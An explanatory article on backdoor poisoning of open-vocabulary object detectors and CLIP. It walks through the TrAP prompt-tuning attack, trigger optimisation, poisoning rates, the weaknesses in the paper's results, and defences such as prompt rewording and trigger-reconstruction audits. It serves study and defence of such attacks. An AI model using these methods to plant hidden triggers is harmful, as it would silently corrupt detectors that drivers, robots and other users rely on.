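# Backdoor poisoning of open-vocabulary object detectors

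## How open-vocabulary detectors work and what a backdoor does to them

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Until a few years ago, nearly all detectors were closed-set, meaning that their builders fixed a list of classes before training, such as eighty everyday objects, and the detector could report only those classes. An open-vocabulary detector takes a text prompt as well as an image and draws boxes around whatever the prompt names, often including kinds of object that were not labelled in its training data. This makes it attractive for robots, self-driving cars and surveillance cameras, where nobody can list in advance everything that might appear.

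A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker of a particular design. The model works normally on images without the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers since 2017 and in closed-set detectors since 2022. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2026) attack the open-vocabulary detectors Grounding DINO and GLIP, and describe their attack as the first on this type of model.

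### One image through Grounding DINO

*Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2023) adds language to an existing closed-set detector. For example, the detector might be given a farmyard photograph of a dog beside a horse, with no cat, and the prompt "cat. dog. horse.", in which full stops separate the class names.

An image encoder, a Swin Transformer, first turns the photograph into more than 10,000 vectors, each summarising one patch of the image at one of several scales. A transformer is a neural network whose elements exchange information through a mechanism called attention. The text encoder, a language model called BERT, turns the prompt into one vector per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. BERT would normally let "cat" influence the vector for "horse" because both are in the same prompt. Liu and colleagues block attention between unrelated class names so that each name keeps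 its own representation.

The detector then fuses the image and text over six layers, in which image vectors and word vectors attend to each other. A vector from the dog's flank takes in information from the word "dog", and the vector for "dog" changes to fit the photograph. This second change matters for security because a patch of pixels can in principle alter how the detector represents the words as well as the object.

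Query selection then narrows the image locations down to 900 candidates, or queries. With the image vectors stacked as the rows of a matrix X_I and the word vectors as the rows of X_T, the rule is:

selected locations = Top₉₀₀ ( max over tokens of X_I X_Tᵀ )

The product X_I X_Tᵀ is a table of dot products, with one row per image location and one column per token. The rule finds the largest entry in each row and selects the 900 rows where that entry is highest. A location on the dog qualifies by matching "dog", even if it matches "cat" and "horse" badly.

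A decoder of six more layers refines the 900 queries. In each layer, the queries exchange information with one another, then with the image, then with the text, and the decoder slightly corrects each query's box. Finally, the detector takes the dot product of each query with each word vector, and a sigmoid function converts the result to a score between 0 and 1.

This last step makes the vocabulary open. A closed-set detector ends in a layer with one row of learned weights per class, and adding a row requires more training. In Grounding DINO, word vectors replace those rows, so typing "zebra" in effect adds a class. During training, a contrastive loss raises the dot product between a region and the words that describe it and lowers the others, while separate losses move the predicted box towards the correct coordinates.

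The raw output always contains 900 boxes, most of them useless. According to the usage notes that Liu and colleagues publish with their code, a box is kept if its highest score exceeds a box threshold (0.35 in the sample script). Its label consists of every word whose score exceeds a text threshold (0.25 in the same script).

### What happens when one score moves

Suppose the farmyard photograph gives the scores below. The scores are invented; the thresholds are those of the sample script.

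| Region | "cat" | "dog" | "horse" | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.04 | dog |
| Horse | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.71 | horse |
| Fence post | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | nothing |
| Dog, with "cat" raised | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.04 | cat (highest score) |
| Dog, with "dog" lowered | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.04 | nothing |
| Fence post, with "dog" raised | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.05 | dog |

If an attacker raises the "cat" score from 0.06 to 0.70, software that takes the highest-scoring word labels the dog a cat. The sample script would return "cat dog" because both scores exceed 0.25, so an attacker facing that script must also lower the "dog" score. Lowering only the "dog" score, from 0.62 to 0.21, removes the animal from the output. Its box is still among the 900, quite possibly in exactly the right place, but none of its scores exceeds the threshold.

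Real margins can be smaller than these. The worked example in the *Grounding DINO* documentation on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detects two cats with scores of 0.468 and 0.426 against a threshold of 0.4. The detector would miss the first cat if its score dropped by 0.07, and the second if its score dropped by 0.03.

### Triggers, attack types and measures

Raj and Arora illustrate the attack with a small sticker pasted on an ambulance. The sticker is a trigger that makes the detector report an ordinary vehicle, so the ambulance loses its right of way. They also review earlier work that uses triggers that are harder to spot, such as faint perturbations across the whole image, or two ordinary things appearing in the same picture, such as a person and a cat.

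An annotation is a pair (c, o) of a class c and a box o. In a misclassification attack, the attacker trains the model to output (t, o) for an object with the trigger on it, where t is a class the attacker chooses. In a disappearance attack, the model learns to output nothing for such an object, and in a generation attack, it learns to output (t, o) where there is no object of class t. These attacks correspond to the last three rows of the table. Chan and colleagues, who brought backdoors to object detectors in 2022 with *BadDet*, split misclassification further into a regional form, which changes the predicted class of the object at the trigger, and a global form, which changes the predicted class of every object in the image.

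An evaluator needs a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1. Sliding a box sideways by a third of its width lowers its IoU with the old position to 0.5, which is the standard cut-off.

Average precision (AP) measures a detector's accuracy on one class. The evaluator goes through all the boxes for that class from most to least confident, recording precision and recall at each step. Precision is the share of boxes so far that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here on a scale of 0 to 100, and mAP is its mean over classes. The protocol of COCO, a widely used test set of everyday scenes, repeats the calculation at IoU cut-offs from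 0.5 to 0.95 and averages the results. Grounding DINO reached 52.5 on COCO zero-shot, meaning that Liu and colleagues trained it without COCO's training images.

A backdoored model can have an excellent AP on clean images, because a competent attacker will design the attack to preserve it. An evaluator can find the backdoor only by also measuring AP on triggered images, which a user who does not know the trigger cannot make.

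Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted, and each study defines its own criteria for success. For misclassification, Raj and Arora count the boxes the model assigns to the target class with confidence and IoU both above 0.5, and divide by the number of objects with a trigger. For disappearance, they count the triggered boxes that vanish, again at 0.5.

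Whether an attack counts as a success depends on that cut-off. If a trigger lowers the dog's score from 0.62 to 0.40, a system with a cut-off of 0.5 would miss the dog, while the sample script would still report it. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) uses 0.5 for closed-set detectors and 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones, citing convention. An ASR measured at one cut-off is therefore a poor guide to how a system with another would behave.

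Raj and Arora themselves point out that a model that has stopped detecting dogs altogether gets a perfect ASR for disappearance, even without a working trigger. A disappearance result therefore means little unless it is reported with a high AP on clean images and a low AP on triggered ones.

### The detectors in use in 2026 and their training data

Grounding DINO is still a standard point of comparison three years after its release. *DetPO* (2026) compares it with YOLOE, SAM 3 and LLMDet, which is Grounding DINO with extra supervision from a large language model. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) lists Grounding DINO with OWLv2, YOLO-World, YOLOE and SAM 3. *Grounding DINO 1.5* (2024) is a successor to the original, and companies can download NVIDIA's *Pretrained Grounding DINO with Commercial License*.

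Many of these detectors are trained on the same few sources. Objects365 provides detection data, which is images with boxes and class names, and GoldG provides grounding data, in which boxes are matched to phrases from a sentence. The rest is captioned web images, which come without boxes, so another model usually draws them. The smaller public Grounding DINO checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) was trained on all of these kinds of data. The larger one was also trained on several more labelled collections, including COCO. Raj and Arora attacked a version from the MMDetection project, which replaces the captioned set with two others, GRIT and V3Det.

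YOLO-World, a faster detector from 2024, trains on 609,000 images from Objects365, 770,000 from GoldG and 246,000 from the web-caption collection CC3M, according to *OVEarth-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of satellite and aerial images. Captioned web images are therefore about 15% of the total. *YOLOE* (2025) trains on Objects365 and GoldG, with COCO's images removed, and uses a ready-made text encoder, MobileCLIP. Its update, *YOLOE-26* (2026), also relies on large detection and grounding datasets. According to Liu and colleagues, OWL-ViT, the predecessor of OWLv2, builds on an image encoder from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and trains on Objects365 and Visual Genome.

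Unlike the other models, Meta's SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) is a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, but it contains a text-driven detector. Meta trained it on 5.2 million images with 4 million distinct phrases, which human and AI checkers verified together, plus 15 outside datasets and a synthetic set that no human checked. Meta released SAM 3.1, an update with faster tracking, on 27 March 2026.

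SAM 3 also scores objects differently, multiplying each candidate's own score by a single "presence" score that estimates whether the named thing is in the image at all. A dog with a score of 0.8 and a presence score of 0.9 ends up at 0.72. If the presence score falls to 0.3, the dog's final score drops to 0.24, and the scores of all other dogs in the image fall by the same proportion. In principle, lowering the presence score could therefore hide a whole class at once, though this is an inference from the architecture and not an experimental result.

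Newer grounding models such as LocateAnything and Rex-Omni, both with about 3 billion parameters, generate box coordinates instead of scoring regions against words, so the arithmetic in the table above does not directly apply to them.

### Where an attacker can intervene

An attacker's earliest opportunity is to poison the pre-training data. Curators of web-scale datasets typically publish links rather than the images themselves, so anyone who later acquires a linked address can change what people download from it. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, consider this realistic for CLIP, where poisoning 0.01% of the data is enough. But for detectors, Raj and Arora consider access to the pre-training data often impractical, and they attack models that are already pre-trained.

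The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the data differ. Most of YOLO-World's images come from labelled collections. A model draws the boxes for the web-captioned images, so a false caption can affect the detector only if it gets through that step. However, Huang and colleagues found an accidental backdoor in CC3M, the web collection that supplies YOLO-World's captioned images.

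One detector's output can also become another's training data. In the first phase of building SAM 3's training set, Carion and colleagues used an off-the-shelf open-vocabulary detector to propose objects, and human annotators then accepted or rejected the results. A backdoor in that detector could have produced wrong labels, which only the annotators could have caught at that stage.

A released checkpoint is a simpler target. Users can download Grounding DINO's weights with a single command from its installation notes, or with one line of code using the Hugging Face library. An attacker who trains a backdoored version and gets people to download it needs no access to anyone's data. Detectors also contain other people's checkpoints. Liu and colleagues took the BERT in Grounding DINO from Hugging Face, so anyone who uses the detector relies on that file too.

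An attacker can also plant a backdoor when a detector is adapted to a particular task. A user with a few hundred labelled images of, say, shellfish may pay an outside party to tune the detector on them, and that party can train in a backdoor while doing so. Raj and Arora's attack, TrAP, works this way. It changes only a small set of added input vectors and leaves the original weights as they were.

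The software around the detector is the least discussed of these places. The prompt and both thresholds are ordinary settings in the calling code. Someone who can edit that code can raise the box threshold from 0.35 to 0.65 without changing the model, which removes the dog, scored at 0.62, but keeps the horse, scored at 0.71. This would not count as a backdoor because it affects every image, and conventional software security deals with it better than any test of the model.

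Huang and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from training manipulation by who runs the training, not by where the attacker gets in. If an outsider slips false examples into the shellfish dataset and the user does the tuning, the attack is data poisoning. If the outsider does the tuning, it is training manipulation. This gives the attacker more power, because they can choose the loss function as well as the data. Inference-time attacks do not alter training.

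| Attack | What the attacker must be able to change | When | Effect on the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | Some of the training examples | Before training that someone else runs | The victim's own training installs the backdoor |
| Training manipulation | The training process, including data and loss function | During pre-training or adaptation | The attacker installs the backdoor, then hands over the model |
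| Inference-time attack | The image, or the scene in front of the camera | After deployment | None |

The best-known inference-time attack on detectors is the adversarial patch, a printed or pasted pattern that an attacker optimises against an unmodified model. For open-vocabulary detectors, Liang and colleagues compute such a patch by lowering the highest similarity between any region and the word "person". A disappearance backdoor lowers the same kind of score, so when a detector draws no box around a person with a patch on their shirt, the output alone may not show which attack caused it.

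Running the same image through a copy of the model from before the suspected tampering can distinguish an adversarial patch from a backdoor trigger. The patch should still work on that copy, since its maker optimised it against an untampered model, while an arbitrary trigger should have no effect. A trigger that the attacker optimised together with the backdoor, as Raj and Arora did, may have a partial effect.

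## A trigger hidden in tuned prompts: the attack on Grounding DINO and GLIP

TrAP (trigger-aware prompt tuning) exploits prompt tuning, a common way of adapting a large model by training only a small set of extra input vectors. These are added alongside the vectors that represent words or image patches, but they don't correspond to any word or patch, so people can't read them. In Raj and Arora's experiments on Grounding DINO, prompt tuning trains about 0.2 million parameters, compared with 21 to 36 million for ordinary fine-tuning of the layers after the two encoders.

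In the attack scenario, a user, Bob, sends a few hundred labelled images to an outside party, Alice, who has full access to the detector and tunes the prompts for him. The detector she returns finds Bob's objects well but also reacts to a trigger she designed. If Bob compared its original weights with the public release, they would still match.

Raj and Arora call outsourced tuning a growing practice but give no figures. There are some signs of a market. *DINO-X* (2024), another open-vocabulary detector, supports "customized prompts" for particular scenarios. In *TrojanWave*, Hanif, Agro and colleagues (2025) describe "Prompt-as-a-Service" for models that process sound and text, and plant a backdoor in them through learned prompts alone. *SABRE-FL* (2025) deals with the same risk in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

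TrAP appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. As of November 2026, no later study seems to have planted a backdoor in an open-vocabulary detector, so the details of TrAP's experiments matter a great deal.

### The forerunner on CLIP

The idea comes from work on CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its vector with one text vector per class, each computed from a prompt such as "a photo of a dog". *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors that a small network computes separately for each image. This is an existing tuning method called CoCoOp, which also has legitimate uses because its prompts work better on unfamiliar material.

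It also lets an attacker change the text vectors by altering the image. Bai and colleagues' trigger is a noise pattern that covers the whole image and is too faint to see. When the trigger is present, the small network produces different prompt vectors, which move the text vector for the attacker's target class towards the image vector. The two vectors match most closely when the trigger changes both of them.

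With 16 labelled examples per class, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of triggered images, averaged over 11 datasets. Accuracy on clean images was 79.6%, compared with 69.3% for CLIP zero-shot and 80.5% for CoCoOp tuning without a backdoor. Bai and colleagues explicitly aimed to beat the zero-shot model because this "encourages customers to use our model".

With learned prompts that stay the same for every image, the backdoor worked on 95.3% of triggered images from the classes used in tuning, but on only 2.2% of those from other classes. With image-dependent prompts, it worked on 99.0% of triggered images from other classes.

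### How the trigger reaches the image and the words

A detector is harder to attack than a classifier because it has to report several objects in one image and place a box around each. To make Grounding DINO label a motorcycle as a bus, Alice has to raise the dot product between the vectors for the motorcycle's region and the word "bus". She can do this by changing either vector or both, and TrAP trains a way to change each.

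Raj and Arora add learned vectors to the input of every layer of the image encoder. Attention processes these vectors together with the image patches, so they can change how the encoder represents a region that contains the trigger. They also put a few learned vectors, shared across classes, before each class name in the text prompt. As in BadCLIP, a small network (the "meta-net") uses the image features to shift those text vectors for each image.

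Alice trains all of this by minimising a sum of two terms:

L_total = L_clean + λ · L_poisoned

L_clean is Grounding DINO's ordinary training loss on Bob's unaltered images with their correct labels. L_poisoned is the same loss on copies of the images with the trigger pasted in, scored against the labels Alice wants: "bus" for each triggered object in a misclassification attack, and no annotation in a disappearance attack. Alice uses the weight λ to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for a stronger backdoor.

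The trigger is also trained. It starts as a patch of random pixels, and each training step adjusts it together with the prompts, so the prompts respond more strongly to it. The attack then uses the same finished patch for every object in every image.

A very small patch gives a weak training signal, so Raj and Arora start with a larger one. At first, the patch is a fifth of the height and width of the object's box, or 4% of its area. Later in training, it shrinks to a tenth of each, or 1% of the area, the size they also use in the main tests. They expect the model to learn the association from the larger patch and retain it when the patch shrinks.

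### Results on six small datasets

Raj and Arora used six datasets from the Object Detection in the Wild benchmark. They put the trigger on every object outside the target class in the misclassification tests, and on every object of the target class in the disappearance tests. The table gives TrAP's results on Grounding DINO, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset (target class) | Training / validation images | Zero-shot mAP | Misclassification: clean mAP | Misclassification: triggered mAP | Misclassification: ASR | Disappearance: target-class AP, clean → triggered |
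| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles (bus) | 878 / 250 | 61.5 | 64.9 | 15.2 | 0.79 | 83.5 → 6.8 |
| Aquarium (jellyfish) | 448 / 127 | 28.3 | 48.0 | 17.3 | 0.88 | 51.4 → 3.6 |
| Shellfish (lobster) | 406 / 116 | 48.9 | 58.5 | 16.5 | 0.75 | 58.4 → 6.9 |
| Thermal (person) | 142 / 41 | 54.2 | 78.2 | 55.0 | 0.92 | 63.9 → 24.6 |
| Aerial Drone (car) | 52 / 15 | 15.1 | 46.0 | 9.6 | 0.83 | 39.8 → 35.2 |
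| Mushrooms (chanterelle) | 41 / 5 | 65.8 | 90.2 | 82.3 | 1.00 | 80.4 → 26.3 |

On Vehicles, the largest dataset, the attack had an ASR of 0.79, so the detector labeled as buses about four in five of the ambulances, cars, motorcycles and trucks with the trigger. The ASR was 0.08 with text-only prompts and 0.64 with image-only prompts.

In the disappearance test, the AP for buses fell from 83.5 to 6.8. AP includes boxes at all confidence levels, so a user could not recover the buses just by lowering the detector's threshold, because wrong boxes would also appear, many ranked above the real buses. Image-only prompts were slightly more effective than TrAP, reducing AP from 84.5 to 3.9. Raj and Arora also trained a generation attack on Vehicles, in which a trigger at a random spot makes the detector report a bus there. It succeeded for 94.4% of triggers, compared with 82.4% for image-only prompts.

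Text-only prompts failed here, although the same technique was enough on CLIP. The trigger's size is a plausible reason. Bai and colleagues' noise covers the entire picture, while TrAP's patch covers 1% of an object, and the meta-net has to detect it in features that describe the whole scene. When Raj and Arora enlarged the patch to half the height and width of the box, the ASR for text-only prompts on Vehicles rose to 0.43, which fits this explanation.

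TrAP itself depends only weakly on trigger size. Its ASR was 0.90 with that large patch and 0.75 with a patch one-twentieth of the box's height and width, which covers 0.25% of the box's area. On a car 200 pixels wide, the smaller patch is 10 pixels wide.

The shrinking schedule and the meta-net add less to the ASR than their prominence in the method suggests. On Vehicles, the ASR was 0.75 when training used the final size throughout, and 0.73 without the meta-net. Two appendix tables list the complete method's ASR as 0.75 rather than 0.79, so differences of this size are hard to interpret.

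The meta-net and the shrinking schedule both matter more for keeping the disappearance attack hidden. The complete method scored an AP of 81.5 for buses on clean images, compared with 70.8 without the meta-net and 77.4 without the shrinking schedule. Both of the lower scores are below the 78.5 that Bob already had zero-shot, so he might well send the model back.

### Why better clean accuracy hides the attack

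Bob would naturally check the tuned detector by comparing it with the one he started from. The tuning raises mAP from 61.5 to 64.9 on Vehicles and from 28.3 to 48.0 on Aquarium. A drop in accuracy would make him suspicious, but the backdoored detector does get better at his task, because L_clean trains the prompts on his own correctly labelled images.

Bob probably could not detect the backdoor by checking whether tuning improved the detector as much as it should have. When Raj and Arora tuned prompts on Vehicles without a backdoor, they got a clean mAP of 66.8 with text-only prompts and 64.0 with image-only prompts. The backdoored detector scored 64.9, so an honest contractor who used image-only prompts would have delivered a slightly worse detector than Alice did.

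The attack also works without tuned prompts. Raj and Arora fine-tuned the detector's own weights with the same two-part loss. Depending on which layers they trained, the detector reached a clean mAP of 67.4 with an ASR of 0.74, or 68.2 with an ASR of 0.67. Prompt tuning still appeals to an attacker because the whole backdoor fits in a small add-on, less than a hundredth the size of the fine-tuned layers.

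### Where the evidence is weak

Text-only tuning has an ASR of 1.00 for disappearance on all six datasets, but the attack has no effect. On Vehicles, the AP for buses is 78.6 on both clean and triggered images.

Raj and Arora attribute such scores to a detector that suppresses the target class everywhere, but that should also lower clean AP, which did not fall here from its zero-shot value of 78.5. More likely, text-only tuning pushed the scores for buses below 0.5 in all images. Every triggered bus then counts as vanished, while AP stays the same because it depends on the order of the scores, not their level. This fits one of the appendix figures, in which the text-only detector misses the same bus with and without the trigger.

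A better measure would subtract the share of target objects the detector misses on clean images at the same cut-off. The tables do not include that share, so the change in AP is the best available evidence that the attack makes objects disappear. By that standard, TrAP clearly works on Vehicles, Aquarium and Shellfish.

The text-only runs also use an optimised patch of the same size, pasted on the same buses, but add no vectors to the image encoder. AP did not change in these runs, so covering 1% of a bus does not lower it by itself, and on Grounding DINO even an optimised patch has little effect unless the attacker also tunes the image side.

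The ASR for misclassification has a related problem. It can count an attack as successful even if the detector still outputs the correct label, or makes the same mistake without the trigger. The Mushrooms dataset illustrates both. TrAP's ASR on it is 1.00, yet mAP falls only from 90.2 to 82.3. In the appendix, Raj and Arora show a mushroom of the other class that the detector labels a chanterelle with or without the trigger. They write in the caption that all methods fail on this dataset in both attacks, which they attribute to overfitting on so few images. But in their main table, they mark the misclassification attack on Mushrooms as a success.

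Mushrooms has five validation images, which are held back from training to measure accuracy. With text-only prompts, adding the trigger raised mAP on Mushrooms from 85.9 to 94.7, which suggests how noisy results from five images are. Aerial Drone has 15 validation images, and TrAP's disappearance attack fails there by the paper's own criterion, which is that the trigger must at least halve the target class's AP. Raj and Arora also chose their training settings by validation performance and list no separate test images, so all the figures may be somewhat flattering.

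The results on GLIP are less certain because Raj and Arora report TrAP's misclassification results twice, in the main text and in the appendix, and the two versions differ. They agree on Vehicles (an ASR of 0.89), Aquarium and Shellfish, and almost agree on Thermal. For Aerial Drone, clean mAP is 38.4 in the main text and 21.6 in the appendix. For Mushrooms, triggered mAP is 35.1 in one version and 90.0 in the other, so it is unclear whether the attack ruins detection or leaves it intact. Raj and Arora explain neither discrepancy. Both are on the two smallest datasets, so the Vehicles result is probably still reliable.

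The GLIP results also weaken the argument that an attacker needs to tune both image and text prompts. On Vehicles, text-only prompts reach an ASR of 0.77 and image-only prompts reach 0.90, slightly above TrAP. In the disappearance tests, each of the three methods meets the paper's criterion on four of the six datasets. On Vehicles, text-only prompts meet it but TrAP and image-only prompts do not, because both leave clean AP for buses below the zero-shot level of 72.3.

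The case for tuning both image and text prompts is stronger on Grounding DINO. Across both attacks, TrAP meets the criteria in 11 of 12 tests, image-only prompts in 8, and text-only prompts in none. TrAP and image-only prompts each have two of their successes on Mushrooms.

It is also unclear how much of the attack's success on GLIP comes from the patch alone, since the attack works even with text-only tuning, which doesn't change GLIP's image encoder. A simple control could test this by pasting the finished trigger onto images and running them through the detector as it was before tuning, but the tables don't include one. If the trigger had a large effect there, part of the measured success would be due to an ordinary adversarial patch.

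On Grounding DINO, the attack on Vehicles had an ASR of 0.48 with a plain, unoptimised checkerboard as the trigger. A checkerboard should have no effect on an untampered detector, so a real backdoor is present. Optimising the trigger probably accounts for a fair part of the 0.79 ASR.

All the triggers are digital. Software pastes the patch at the centre of each labelled box and resizes it to a fixed fraction of the box's height and width, so the patch is a wide rectangle on a bus photographed from the side and nearly square on one photographed from the front. A printed sticker has a fixed shape. It also fades, catches glare and tilts away from the camera, and a detector may see it off-centre or half hidden. None of these experiments tests whether TrAP would work under those conditions, so the ambulance sticker in Raj and Arora's introduction is an untested example.

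### Rewording "Bus" as "A Bus"

Raj and Arora tried three kinds of defence that work on the finished detector while it runs. They left out defences that retrain the model, reasoning that Bob had outsourced the training.

One defence blanks out random squares of the image to try to break up the trigger. With 10% of the squares blank, the ASR on Vehicles stayed at 0.79. With half blank, it fell to 0.63, but clean mAP fell from 64.9 to 43.9, far below the untuned model's score. Another defence, PAD, looks for adversarial patches and masks them. Against the checkerboard trigger, it raised the ASR slightly, from 0.48 to 0.50, because it often masked parts of the vehicle instead of the patch.

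The remaining defence costs nothing. The user types a different name for the target class.

| Name in the prompt | Clean mAP | Triggered mAP | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bus | 64.9 | 15.2 | 0.79 |
| Buses | 64.0 | 24.3 | 0.71 |
| Omnibus | 63.5 | 30.3 | 0.49 |
| A Bus | 62.9 | 29.4 | 0.04 |

Adding one article almost eliminates the attack, at least as measured by ASR. Raj and Arora suspect that the prompts overfitted to the exact name "Bus". This is plausible because the class names never changed during training, so the learned vectors always preceded the same word, and the loss did not reward a backdoor that also worked for similar phrases.

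The mAP results are less encouraging. With "A Bus" in the prompt, the detector scores only 29.4 on triggered images, which is less than half its clean score and no better than with "Omnibus", where the ASR is 0.49. So the new wording stops the detector from confidently labelling a motorcycle as a bus, but it does not restore the detector's accuracy. The false "bus" boxes may still be there with scores just under 0.5, or the correct labels may have lost confidence. These figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. For a self-driving car, missing a motorcycle could be worse than mistaking it for a bus.

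The drop may also have a more mundane cause, which is that "A Bus" has two word vectors where "Bus" has one. If the software averages the scores of the words in a name, the extra word could lower every score for the class, including those of real buses. Clean mAP would barely change, for the same reason that it did not reveal the suppressed scores under text-only tuning. Anyone considering the defence should first check how many clean buses it loses at the threshold in use.

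The weakness helps a user only if their wording differs from the attacker's. Bob's own labels use the word "Bus", so he will probably type it too. If he knows to reword his prompts, he loses about 2 of the 3.4 points of mAP he gained from the tuning.

A defender could instead run both wordings and look for objects on which the results disagree. But untampered detectors also react to wording, so the defender would need to measure how much disagreement is normal. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) is a benchmark built to measure this sensitivity, using synonyms, plurals and paraphrases of the same class name.

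*Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) reports that merging the answers from several prompt wordings made results more consistent but no more accurate, and often selected a worse region. Those experiments used a closed-set detector with CLIP choosing among its boxes, so the findings may not apply to Grounding DINO.

Raj and Arora say an attacker could probably remove the weakness shown by the "A Bus" result by training on varied names for the target class, but they leave this conjecture for future work.

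BadCLIP is not evidence for this, because Bai and colleagues tested on new data with the same target class they had used in training. The backdoor carried over to new classes 99.0% of the time, but only the other class names changed, and the target's own name is the one that matters here.

Better support comes from chat models that take images. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, trained such models to give a fixed refusal whenever a trigger appeared in the image, pairing the trigger with many different questions. When the trigger was present, the trained models barely reacted to the text, so the backdoor did not depend on the question's wording. Alice could presumably do something similar with "bus", "buses" and "a bus", with little extra effort.

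Rong and colleagues based a defence on this insensitivity. They replace every token of the question with a random one and compare the model's answers before and after. A clean model's answer changes and becomes less certain, while a triggered model gives the same answer with the same confidence. On the chat model LLaVA, the defence cut the ASR on a set of science questions from 98.7% to zero, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

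Rewording the prompt would defeat a backdoor tied to one wording, but Alice can train one that survives rewording and still passes Rong and colleagues' test. A clean detector should give the same answer for "bus", "buses" and "a bus", so a backdoor that works for all three looks normal. The test would catch only a backdoor that also fired on nonsense words, and Alice has no reason to train one.

The rewording result comes from one dataset, one target class and three alternative names. It shows that this particular backdoor was brittle, and an attacker who has read the paper would know what to fix.

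### Auditing the prompts before use

Before deploying the detector, Bob can give it to an independent auditor, an option Raj and Arora did not test. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), including Arora, developed such an audit for prompt-tuned CLIP classifiers in *CLIP-Inspector*.

Many existing tests look for corrupted encoders, but a prompt-tuned CLIP has clean encoders. Jindal and colleagues try to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, they search for a faint noise pattern that pushes 1,000 unrelated images into that class. The search performs poorly for clean classes. For a backdoored class, it quickly succeeds on most images because it can exploit the shortcut that the attacker introduced in training. Their audit flags a model when one class stands out from the others.

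They tested the audit on ten clean models and 40 backdoored ones, and it classified 47 of the 50 correctly. It raised a false alarm on one clean model and missed two backdoors, all on datasets whose classes the model could not easily distinguish. They also tested it against an attacker who knew about the audit and trained the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger. The audit still found those backdoors, and the precaution reduced the attack's success by 30 to 40% on average.

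An auditor with a small set of labelled images can also repair the model by tuning it further on images that carry the reconstructed trigger and their correct labels. This cut the average ASR from 84% to 6% and barely changed clean accuracy. The result suggests that retraining may help Bob, since an auditor could use the few hundred labelled images he owns.

All of this concerns classifiers that give one label per image, so the search would need changes to work on a detector. TrAP's trigger sits on a single object, so the auditor would have to search for patches on regions rather than noise over the whole image. A disappearance backdoor has no target class, so the search would have to look for patterns that lower scores instead of raising them. The audit also needs a list of classes to try, and an open vocabulary has no fixed list, but Bob's own label set would be a sensible place to start.

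Prompt tuning also makes it easy to compare the detector with an untampered copy, though Raj and Arora did not try this as a defence. Bob can run the same image through the public release with and without Alice's prompts, then inspect the objects for which the outputs differ. A motorcycle labelled as a bus only when the prompts are active would be suspicious. On Vehicles the two detectors differ by 3.4 points of mAP, so tuning might cause few enough legitimate differences to review by hand. On Aquarium they differ by almost 20 points, so most of the differences Bob found would be improvements from the tuning.

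## Poisoned image and caption pairs in web-scale pre-training

Comparing a tuned detector with the public release, as Bob might do, only works if the public release is clean. An attacker could have poisoned it during pre-training, through the web images and captions that vision-language models use to learn which words match which images. This is harder than tampering with Bob's prompts, because the attacker controls neither the training nor most of the data. But a successful attack could affect everyone who uses the model.

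Nearly all the evidence on this route comes from CLIP, which draws no boxes.

### How a trigger becomes attached to a word

CLIP's two encoders turn an image and a caption into vectors of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs, often 1,024, and computes the similarity s_jk between every image j and every caption k. The loss for image j is:

L_j = −log p_jj, where p_jk = exp(s_jk / τ) / Σₘ exp(s_jm / τ)

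Here p_jk is the share of image j's total match that goes to caption k. The learned temperature τ controls how strongly the largest similarities dominate. The loss is close to zero when the image matches its own caption far better than the other 1,023. CLIP also computes the same kind of loss for each caption against all N images, then averages all 2N terms.

The derivatives show how training moves the vectors:

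∂L_j/∂s_jj = −(1 − p_jj)/τ, and ∂L_j/∂s_jk = p_jk/τ for every other caption k

Training pulls an image towards its own caption with a strength proportional to 1 − p_jj, and pushes it away from captions it wrongly matches.

Suppose an attacker adds a photograph of a street with a small checkerboard in one corner, captioned "a banana on a kitchen table". At first the image and caption match badly, so p_jj is near zero and the pull is close to its maximum. An ordinary pair with p_jj = 0.9 exerts only a tenth of that. The model might memorise a single false pair, but if there are 300, each showing a different scene, the images share only the checkerboard. Thousands of clean street photographs also keep pulling streets towards captions about streets. The easiest way for the model to lower the loss on the false pairs is then to treat the checkerboard as a sign of bananas.

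Training could also fit the false pairs by changing the text encoder, so that the embeddings of sentences about bananas move towards those of street images. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, the first study of such attacks on models like CLIP, Carlini and Terzis (2021) made this unlikely by using many different captions that mention the target. Moving the embedding of the triggered image is simpler than moving the embeddings of all those captions.

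The link carries over to a zero-shot classifier without further training or poisoned labels. Poisoning moves the embeddings of triggered images close to those of sentences about bananas, and the classifier's prompt "a photo of a banana" is embedded in the same region. Carlini and Terzis built their backdoors using only captions that were already in the training data, not the classifier's prompts.

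### Three hundred pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the roughly 3 million image and caption pairs in CC3M. The trigger was a 16 × 16 checkerboard on a 224 × 224 image, or 0.5% of its area. They trained 32 models at each of three poisoning rates. With 300 poisoned pairs (0.01% of the dataset), the attack made the model choose the attacker's class from ImageNet's 1,000 about half the time. Accuracy on clean images did not fall measurably.

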